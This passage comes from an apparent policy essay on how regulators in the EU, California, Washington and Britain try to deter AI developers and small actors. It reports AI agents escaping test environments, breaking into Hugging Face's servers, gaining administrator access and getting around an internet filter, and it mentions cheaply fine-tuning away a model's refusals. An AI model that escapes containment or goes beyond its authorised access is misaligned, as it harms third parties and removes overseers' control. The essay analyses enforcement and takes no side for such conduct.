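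The second set gives an early indication of how companies respond to a rule that cannot yet be enforced. The duty to publish a summary began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. Publishing a summary is much less of a burden than delaying a model, yet more than 30 companies had not done so. Some may not have been required to yet, because the Act gives models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. If most of the others publish now that they have received a formal request, this will be some of the first direct evidence that enforcing the Act changes behaviour.

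OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which ones affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies replied on 24 November.

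Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The earlier sections assumed that a developer knows whether it has broken a rule and that the regulator has to find out. When neither knows, a threat can still encourage the developer to monitor its agents, but only if the developer can be punished for violations it did not know about.

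On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. The plan could still change, and the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any fine would come long after the Commission opened proceedings. Under the Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest online platforms, the Commission fined Apple and Meta 13 months after opening cases against them in March 2024. Its first fine on X under the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content and transparency, came two years after it opened proceedings. At those speeds, proceedings opened in January 2027 would end in a fine between February 2028 and January 2029. OpenAI and Anthropic would have released several more generations of models by then, and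 a fine that far away does less to deter a company racing to release its next model.

Limited staff could slow the work further. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 employees, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and to act before another major incident. The August requests only partly followed that advice, since more than 30 recipients got them because of missing paperwork. But those cases should take less work than investigating how an agent escaped, and they may show other companies that the Office checks compliance.

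### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The Commission's case could fail if the AI Act did not apply to the tests in which the models escaped. Some lawyers conclude that it did not, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

A Commission official gave the press a different reading, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The article says that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal battles with the companies.

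The Commission has at least three arguments. First, Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may make this argument by treating the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Second, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the break-ins affected Hugging Face's real servers. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test environment. Third, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that only one of the two models was unreleased. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a special version of the released model, with the usual safeguards off.

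The courts' decision on whether the Act covers testing matters more for deterrence than the size of the fine. Suppose a company with $40 billion in revenue faces the maximum fine of $1.2 billion, and believes there is a 40% chance that the Commission will impose it and a 50% chance that the courts will then uphold it. The expected fine is $240 million. If the courts decide that the Act does not cover testing, the expected fine for every careless test falls to zero, however high the maximum.

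The official's reading would also leave a gap, because a developer that ran a careless test would face punishment only if its model escaped. The Article 55 argument would let the Commission act earlier, since a poor risk assessment breaks the rule whether or not anything escapes.

OpenAI could also argue that the attack happened too early for a fine. Its duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to punish a breach began on 2 August 2026, after the attack had ended. A court might refuse to allow a fine for what happened in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it fined OpenAI for a failure that continued into August, a later incident, or a misleading answer to one of its requests.

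### The price of fining an American company

Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google for breaking the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The Commission must expect a similar response if it fines OpenAI or Anthropic, especially because American dominance in AI is one of Trump's main aims.

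Some retaliation has already gone beyond threats. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X €120 million, the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and to four people from campaign groups. A visa ban does little damage to Europe's economy, but officials who personally risk one might hesitate to pursue a case that would benefit the public.

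The Google fine is evidence that the Commission will punish a large American company despite such threats, but weaker evidence that the punishment will be large enough to deter. Google's parent company had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, and the Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of revenue, so €890 million was roughly a fortieth of the maximum. If the Commission imposed the same fraction of the maximum under the AI Act, the company with $40 billion in revenue would pay about $30 million. That is less than the $165 million it gained in the earlier example by skipping a safety test that would have delayed a release by a month.

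Political conditions for enforcement may have improved slightly since November. Uuk's newsletter summarises a *Financial Times* report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, helped by public worry about AI and data centres, and that the EU hopes a weakened Trump will be more open to a global agreement. But the president can still impose some tariffs without Congress, so the risk of retaliation remains.

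Campaigners argue that the Commission will lose credibility if it holds back. The groups behind the summer letter mentioned in an earlier section wanted it to use its powers early. In a second letter, sent to EU leaders in the autumn, The Future Society and two other groups asked the Commission to be ready to escalate from information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported the letter. According to Uuk, the signatories also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

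Unused penalties can also mean that companies are complying, so the campaigners' argument is strongest when a violation is public and the regulator does nothing. Everyone in the industry knows about the Hugging Face attack, so if the Commission quietly closes the case, other developers may reasonably lower their estimate of p, the chance of punishment. If it decides that the Act does not apply, it could limit the damage by publishing its reasons and asking legislators to close the gap. The period that Touzet thought would set the tone ends in early February 2027.

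### California went to court

California moved faster than Brussels. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI's announcement. He had said that developers were responsible for cyberattacks during testing as well as after release (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state does not have to settle whether a special AI law covers unreleased models, because it relies on older, broader laws.

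The suit claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested models. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a community. Neither claim comes from SB 53, although a breach of another law can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53 so far.

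California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of about 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be around $400,000, which is trivial for the company. A court could instead count misleading statements, which could be far more numerous. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. The possible fine depends mostly on how a judge counts violations, so neither OpenAI nor its competitors can estimate it well.

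The other remedies may matter more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profit from the risky ones. Taking the profit would remove the gain from skipping a precaution, but the state would have to work out how much an experimental test earned. An order to test models in secure environments and monitor them would be easier to define, and a judge could punish OpenAI if it later disobeyed.

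OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. According to the complaint, however, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

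OpenAI is right that others had similar incidents. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen also mentioned Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. Starting with one company can still deter the rest if they think they are next, as in the numbered lists of taxpayers described earlier. Bonta said in September that he was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*), but he has not said in what order he would pursue companies or what would make him pursue one first. A competitor could decide to improve its testing. It could also decide not to tell the state how often it has lost control, since OpenAI's own figure of 80 has become one of the best-known facts in the case against it.

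California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a serious counterexample to the idea that governments never dare to punish a company they depend on. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI-related venture capital in California reached $366 billion in 2026. About half was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued anyway. He is elected separately from the governor and does not write the budget, so he has less to lose by upsetting the industry. But the state gives up less by filing a suit than by winning it and forcing OpenAI to stop an important project. Other developers would learn more about the state's resolve from a weak settlement than they did from the filing.

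Other plaintiffs add to the pressure. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that they say ChatGPT caused to children and other users, according to the Associated Press. On 12 November, a coalition of consumer and online safety groups sued five leading AI companies to stop them from developing new models (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). A judge would have to take a drastic step to grant their request, but the case does not depend on any official's willingness to confront the industry.

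### What Washington has done

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Reuters described this as the first formal US enforcement action to examine agents that go beyond their limits, according to Observator News' *Investigaţie deschisă asupra OpenAI de procurorul general al Californiei*. The FTC's immediate threat is limited because it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order, and can seek penalties if the company then breaks it.

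On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

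The accord could still have some legal effect through other laws. California's case rests partly on the claim that OpenAI broke a public promise of strict controls. A company that advertises its commitment to the accord and then neglects its controls might face the same accusation from a state or the FTC. This risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

Meanwhile, Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, and Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI. A successful attempt might override SB 53, but not necessarily the general consumer and nuisance laws that California is using against OpenAI, which is another advantage of relying on those laws.

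The administration did quickly carry out one threat against a large developer, but the dispute was about military use. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow the armed forces to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked these measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

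So a government that depends on a developer will sometimes punish it within days, if officials want to and do not have to prove a violation first. Developers may also have drawn the wrong lesson about safety from the episode. If a company can lose government business for keeping a restriction on its model, it risks being punished for caution. The formula in the earlier section called this risk r, the chance of punishment for a company that complies. Supporters of the Pentagon would reply that elected officials, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. The case is little evidence of whether Washington would punish a developer for being careless.

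### What earlier sanctions achieved

Governments had punished AI companies before 2026, mostly under privacy law. Orders that cut off a service have usually produced quicker results than fines.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. In December 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, so it cost the company little more than legal fees.

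Something similar happened with Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it because people were using it to make sexual images of real people, and Britain and California opened investigations. Within days X announced new limits on editing such images, which is faster than a fine could have worked. Several governments acted at once amid a public outcry, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the blocks.

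Regulators cannot always collect the fines they impose. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined the face-recognition company Clearview AI more than €90 million in total, but Clearview is American, has no office in the EU and has largely ignored the fines. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to millions of Europeans, so the European Commission has far more to threaten them with.

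One of the largest payments over how a developer built its models came from a private lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is more than the maximum AI Act fine for a company with $40 billion in revenue, and no official had to decide to impose it. But the authors could identify the books, and copyright law sets damages for each one. Someone hacked by an AI agent would have to prove which system did it and how much the damage cost.

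### Do the companies' own pauses show deterrence?

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error) for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

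OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September. According to the Press Trust of India, this came after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access on 20 September. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The threat of sanctions may have contributed to these pauses, which delayed the companies in a competitive market, but the evidence is mixed. The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August, and OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. But OpenAI had not yet received a formal EU request, and it restarted its largest run the day before the first requests went out. Every pause also came soon after a break-in or a bad test result, which would have worried the company for several reasons besides sanctions.

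| Possible reason | What it would lead a company to do | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of fines or orders | Take precautions when enforcement becomes likelier, mainly where the law clearly applies | The pauses followed incidents and covered training, where the AI Act's reach is disputed |
| Protecting its own systems | Stop until it has repaired the weakness | California alleges that agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems |
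| Reputation | Act visibly after bad publicity | OpenAI published its findings and announced its pauses |
| Lawsuits by victims | Warn those affected and document its precautions | OpenAI notified affected organisations |
| Concern about safety | Hold back even when nobody outside knows of a problem | OpenAI shelved a release because of internal tests |

Fear of fines looks like the weakest of these explanations on its own, because the companies gave up most in an area where the Commission may have no power. A company worried mainly about the AI Act would probably have concentrated on released models and on answering the AI Office. Fear of punishment more broadly is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, which could lead to lawsuits, investigations by several states and new legislation. Shelving a release could also look prudent to a company that expects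 to appear in court.

The reasons also affect one another. Bad publicity makes prosecutors more interested, and an investigation produces more bad publicity. Even when a manager already wants a precaution because they care about safety, the risk of a fine can help them win an argument with colleagues who want to release a model sooner.

Changes in enforcement that do not coincide with an incident would provide better evidence. If the Commission opened proceedings after a month without incidents and developers then tightened their testing, fear of sanctions would be a more convincing explanation. Researchers could also compare companies that depend on the European market to different degrees. If fear of sanctions drives behavior, a developer that earns a third of its revenue in Europe should respond more to the Commission than one that earns almost nothing there, while both should respond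 similarly to a new security flaw. However, there are so few companies that one unusual chief executive could distort the comparison.

Court cases could help to establish why individual companies paused. As its lawsuit proceeds, California can demand OpenAI's emails and board papers from July to September, which may show whether executives discussed fines, customers, security or the danger of the models themselves when they decided to pause.

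## Why are small developers and hobbyists hard to deter?

OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's November questions within three weeks, but many smaller actors have less reason to answer. A hobbyist may not know that a rule exists, regulators may be unable to reach an anonymous developer, and someone who wants to hurt people may accept the punishment. But a regulator can easily find a small company with a registered office, and a fine could close it, so the greater danger may be that the law deters such companies too much.

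### What small actors can do

A small company typically builds a product, such as a photo editor or a customer-service chatbot, on a model that someone else trained. A hobbyist might download an open-weight model, retrain it on a few hundred examples and give away the result. An anonymous developer abroad may do the same work for money through a website whose owner is hard to trace. Someone who wants to cause harm may develop nothing and need only access to a model.

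People can run large models and remove their safeguards without a large developer's budget. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a graphics card made for video games. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, which is too much for most home computers, but people can rent a suitable server for tens of dollars an hour. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues used one graphics processor and less than $200 to retrain Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which then refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two tests.

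Training a model that matches the best available still takes a large developer's money, chips and staff, but small actors can misuse a model that a large developer has already trained. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic could close that criminal's accounts, but it could not have cut off access to an open-weight model running on a private server.

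### Where the threat fails

The table takes each group through the five requirements set out at the start. The entries are tendencies, and individual cases can differ.

| Requirement | Small company with an office | Hobbyist | Anonymous developer abroad | Person who wants to cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rule | Often unsure of the details | Often unaware | Usually aware | Usually aware |
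| Detection | Likely after a complaint | Unlikely unless the work spreads | Likely for a public website | Often only after the harm |
| Attribution | Easy | Possible with a platform's help | Often fails | Varies |
| Sanction that hurts | Could ruin the company | Little money to take | Fines hard to collect | May not care |
| Will to impose it | Fairly strong | Weak for minor breaches | Limited by foreign courts | Strong |
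| Main problem | Too much deterrence | Ignorance and low risk of detection | Attribution and collection | Indifference to punishment |

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban is a useful test because all four groups could breach it. According to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), it covers selling, launching and using such systems, and carries the AI Act's highest fines. As agreed in May, it applies both to tools made to produce this material and to tools that a company sells without reasonable safety measures to prevent it (Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026)).

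A small company that sells a photo editor has good reason to take the ban seriously, because its name is on the product and anyone can complain to the authorities or go to court. But it may not know which safety measures count as reasonable. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

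A hobbyist who uploads a modified image model may never have heard of the ban, or may assume that free software is exempt. The AI Act does exempt much free and open-source software, but not from its bans. The authorities may not notice one file among the millions on a site such as Hugging Face, and if they do, the site may have little more than an email address for the uploader. The authorities may also see little point in pursuing someone who made no money, especially when they can bring only a few cases and thousands of others have done the same.

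An anonymous developer who charges for fake nude images probably knows about the ban. Regulators can easily find the website because customers have to be able to find it. But the owner can still hide behind a false name, a company registered in a secretive jurisdiction and cryptocurrency payments.

Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner only needs to use the tool. Stanciuc writes that the Act covers users too, but its duties for users generally don't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity. National criminal law will therefore probably matter more for them than the Act's fines.

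### Companies that regulators can name but not reach

Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, did not hide its identity, yet European regulators have been unable to make it pay. The company says it has collected more than 60 billion images, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*. The Austrian privacy group noyb says Clearview has paid none of its fines from four EU countries, which total nearly €100 million. On 16 May 2024, the Dutch authority alone fined it €30.5 million and issued four orders that would effectively require it to stop operating in the EU (Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024)).

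Clearview has no office in the EU, so each national authority can fine it, but only on behalf of people in its own country, as heise online's *Clearview* explains. More fines make little difference if nobody can collect them. Clearview is still contesting a British fine of £7.5 million, and argues that its work for foreign police falls outside British law.

American claimants got further because they could sue Clearview in US courts. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave people in its database a 23% stake in the company. The stake was then worth about $52 million. Clearview did not have enough cash to pay them, so the judgment-proof problem remained even though the court had jurisdiction over the company.

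European campaigners and officials have therefore turned their attention to the people who run Clearview. According to heise online, the Dutch authority was examining whether it could hold managers personally liable, though lawyers disagree about whether data-protection law allows this. noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose executives to prison. An arrest warrant would matter mainly to managers who want to visit Europe.

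Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, has a longer record with small online companies. It enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires websites to protect people from illegal content and keep children away from pornography. By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling over £7 million on 11 providers, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a parliamentary committee. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, about 2% of the total.

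Griffiths explains that if a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can obtain a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them. Otherwise, it has to trace people and assets in another country and hope that a court there will recognise a British judgment. Some providers have deliberately registered in places that require companies to disclose little. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, but Ofcom's early cases mostly involved smaller services based abroad, so its record cannot yet confirm this.

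The American discussion forum 4chan has openly defied Ofcom. Though not an AI developer, it presents Ofcom with the same difficulty as a foreign AI company that sells nothing in Britain. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring requests for information. By March 2026 daily penalties had raised the amount to £26,000, and 4chan had not paid (LBC, *4Chan fined £450,000 by Ofcom for not protecting children from pornography*). Ofcom then fined it another £520,000, including £450,000 for having no age checks (Ofcom, *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*). 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated cartoon of a giant hamster (City AM, *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine*).

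4chan also sued Ofcom in the United States. A judge in Washington dismissed the case on 15 September 2026, but said that Ofcom would most likely have to enforce any British judgment in the United States, where 4chan could defend itself (The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator*). *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) takes this as a sign that American courts would refuse to help Ofcom, but the judge did not decide that point, and Byrne is hardly neutral. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes Byrne supporting two bills in Congress that would let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders. If either passes, a regulator that fines a small American website could fail to collect the fine and also be sued.

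By contrast, Itai Tech, which runs the fake-nude site Undress.cc, blocked British users shortly after Ofcom opened an investigation. Ofcom took this into account and fined it £50,000 for lacking age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information. By March 2026 it was the only fined company that had paid, according to Hoddinott and Storey's *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*. But Ofcom had punished it for exposing children to pornography, not for making nude images of people without their consent. The block also doesn't stop someone in another country from uploading a British woman's photograph.

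| Target | Penalty | Amount paid | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Nearly €100m from four EU countries | None, according to noyb | Clearview disregarded the EU decisions, according to noyb |
| 4chan | £546,000, before further daily penalties | None by March 2026 | It refused to comply |
| Itai Tech | £55,000 | All of it | It blocked British users |
| All 11 providers fined by Ofcom | Over £7m | £135,000 | Most added protections or left Britain |

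Ofcom has been much more successful at changing what companies do than at collecting fines. On 20 October 2026 its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that three of the 11 services were still available in Britain and had not reduced the risks (LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*). Nine days later she said that nine of the 11 companies had either added the protections Ofcom wanted or left the country (LBC's *Ofcom 'chasing down' unpaid social media fines*).

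Companies may have changed their conduct but not paid their fines for several reasons. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site that keeps breaking the rules, but not merely because a company hasn't paid, according to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine*. A company that has complied therefore has little more to lose by not paying the fine. British customers may also be a small part of its business.

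A website can earn money in Britain until Ofcom notices it, then block British visitors and keep the earnings. The block is good for British users but a weak deterrent to the next company. Blocking is even less useful for AI models. Someone who runs a model on a website can block a country, but someone who has released a model for download cannot stop people there from using copies they already have.

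### Prosecuting individuals

Prosecutors can threaten individuals with prison whether or not they could pay a fine. In October 2024 a court in Bolton, England, sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years. He had used AI software to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images and made about £5,000 selling such images online. The sentence also covered encouraging other people to rape children, so someone who only made images should expect a shorter one. Police caught him after he offered to make images for an undercover officer.

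In the United States, prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg of using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make thousands of sexual images of children who did not exist. They began investigating after Instagram reported that he had sent such images to a boy. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, because a 1969 Supreme Court decision protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The judge let the production and distribution charges go ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal.

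Courts have treated young offenders more leniently. In July 2024, a youth court in Badajoz, Spain, gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation for making and sharing fake nude images of girls at their schools. The girls' parents had gone to the police.

In all three cases the authorities learned of the images because their makers had shown or offered them to someone else. A person who makes images at home and shows nobody is much less likely to be caught. Customers can also be caught through the seller. In February 2025 Europol announced that police had identified 273 suspects connected to one Danish man's platform for AI-generated abuse images, and had arrested 25.

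Living abroad protects an offender only while they stay there. When Australia's online safety regulator ordered Anthony Rotondo to remove fake sexual images of Australian women, he replied that the notice meant nothing to him because he was not a resident. Police arrested him in 2023 after he travelled to Australia, and in September 2025 a federal court fined him A$343,500.

There is little evidence on how many people these cases deter. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for abuse material, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The threat of prosecution clearly did not prevent this increase, although video tools improved so much in that time that the number might have risen under any policy.

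### People who accept the punishment

In the formula p × s > g, the values of the sanction s and the gain g depend on how much each matters to the offender. Someone who expects to die has nothing to lose from a prison sentence or a fine, so s is close to zero even if the police are sure to identify them. For example, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, asked ChatGPT for information about explosives, and on 1 January 2025 he shot himself just before his Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas.

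Many people who want to cause harm have something to lose. An extortionist wants to be free to spend the money, and someone who makes fake nudes of a colleague may fear losing their job. Deterrence can work on both if they think the police will catch them. It can also work on people whose help a determined attacker needs, such as a supplier who would lose their business for selling dangerous materials without checks.

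For the worst harms, however, deterring most people may not be enough. If 1,000 people wanted to use AI in a mass attack and the threat of prison deterred 99% of them, ten would remain. If each of those ten had a 5% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 40%. These numbers are invented, and an attacker would still need materials and practical skill as well as a model. But a 99% deterrence rate, which would be excellent for ordinary crime, would leave an intolerable risk here.

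### Why a penalty cannot recall a released model

If a company runs a model on its own computers, a regulator can order it to switch the model off. When a developer publishes the weights, other people make copies that the developer does not control. Deleting its own copy may then not stop the harm, and threatening a larger fine would not change that.

Model weights are hard to withdraw once people have downloaded them. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted a download link on 4chan. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but copies kept circulating. In August 2024, the AI company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page after researchers had found child abuse images in the data used to train it. Other people had already saved the model and uploaded it elsewhere.

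Suppose a model causes €1 million of harm a month and a regulator takes a year to order its withdrawal. If the model runs only on the company's computers, the order limits the total to €12 million. If people can download the model and use their copies for five years, the total is €60 million, and the order prevents almost none of it. The developer also cannot fix a newly discovered flaw in those copies. It can publish a safer version, but people who want the flaw will keep the old one.

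Penalties for releasing weights therefore have to deter developers before the release, which makes the regulator's commitment problem worse. Punishing a company that runs its own model can both stop the harm and warn others. After weights are released, warning others is often the only reason left to punish the developer, and a small developer's punishment may attract little attention.

Removing a model from the main download sites makes it harder for casual users to find, and people may abandon old models as better ones appear. But neither would stop someone who has saved a copy and finds it good enough for an attack.

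### When the threat deters too much

Most small developers mean no harm, and many run identifiable businesses. A rule that barely affects an anonymous website may frighten these developers into giving up useful products. Britain's Online Safety Act had a similar effect on small forums. In December 2024 Dee Kitchen, who ran a London cycling forum and a platform that hosted about 300 other small communities, announced that they would all close before the new duties began. Kitchen considered the personal liability too great for a volunteer. The cycling forum survived because other people took it over. 4chan, which has no assets in Britain, carried on as before.

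Kitchen's chance of a fine was probably tiny. Ofcom says it regulates more than 100,000 companies, and Dawes told MPs it had opened 41 investigations. But the maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is greater, and a volunteer cannot easily judge how likely a fine is. Careful people may overestimate the risk of punishment under a new law, as early file-sharers overestimated their risk of a lawsuit.

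Even a company that expects to win any case can find a market unprofitable. Suppose a small photo-editing company makes €100,000 a year in profit in the EU before regulatory costs. Keeping the required records costs €80,000 a year, and each year there is a 10% chance of an investigation that would cost €300,000 in legal fees even if the company had done nothing wrong. Its expected regulatory costs are €110,000 a year, which is more than its profit, so it leaves. An owner with all their savings in the company may leave even when the expected costs are somewhat below the profit, because an investigation could wipe out those savings.

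Research on privacy law suggests this danger is real. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the EU's data-protection regulation led about a third of available apps to leave the Google Play store and cut new apps by about half. Some of the apps that left may have relied on intrusive data collection, so their loss was not entirely bad. The estimates also don't distinguish the effect of fear of fines from that of the ordinary expense of complying.

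Excessive deterrence and the judgment-proof problem can affect the same company. A start-up with €500,000 in assets would lose everything if it were fined €500,000, and it could lose no more than that if it caused a €5 billion disaster. It may therefore spend too much on avoiding a paperwork fine and too little on preventing a catastrophe. Clear rules and free advice would reduce its fear of accidental breaches, while safety checks before release would deal with the rare product that could cause great harm.

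To lighten the burden, the EU set lower maximum fines for small companies and simplified documentation for small and mid-sized firms in the 2026 law that introduced the ban on sexual images (Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). This helps most with routine costs, but a company unsure whether its safeguards are "reasonable" still has to guess.

### Who should pay when someone else misuses a model?

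Victims often cannot find the person who misused a model or collect damages from them, so they may want to sue whoever released it. Many open-source developers object that they cannot see or control what strangers do with their work. Computer scientist Andrew Ng, who opposed California's SB 1047, compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He wanted the law to regulate harmful uses, not the general technology.

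Developers who give their work away also have an economic argument against full liability. Suppose a free model brings 100,000 people €20 of benefit each, or €2 million in total, and causes €500,000 in expected harm through misuse. Releasing it gains society €1.5 million, but a developer who must pay for all the harm and earns nothing from the benefits expects to lose €500,000. Unlike a company that sells its model, a volunteer cannot raise the price to cover this liability.

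Critics of liability add that open models help academics study AI, let users keep their data on their own machines and give customers an alternative to a few large companies. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that a fair assessment should count only marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. They found that most research on misuse such as cyberattacks or biological weapons had not measured this added harm. The case that open models add risk is much stronger for sexual images, because open image models let people make realistic ones cheaply and in private.

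The objection to liability is convincing against a rule that holds a developer liable for every later misuse. It is weaker when the developer could have foreseen the misuse and prevented it cheaply. The comparison with a motor no longer works, for example, if a company trains an image model on abuse material that it could have filtered out. A rule that imposed liability only for failing to take such precautions would still let the volunteer in the example release the model, provided the precautions were affordable.

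The EU's ban takes roughly this approach for tools not made to produce sexual images, since it requires reasonable safety measures, not perfect control. Applying that standard to open-weight models will be difficult. Lermen and colleagues showed how cheaply someone can remove refusals trained into a model, so a court might decide that such training is not a serious safeguard. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, but users can still retrain the model on the missing images. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022, and many hobbyists kept using the older version.

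## Do rules on large developers still work when capabilities spread?

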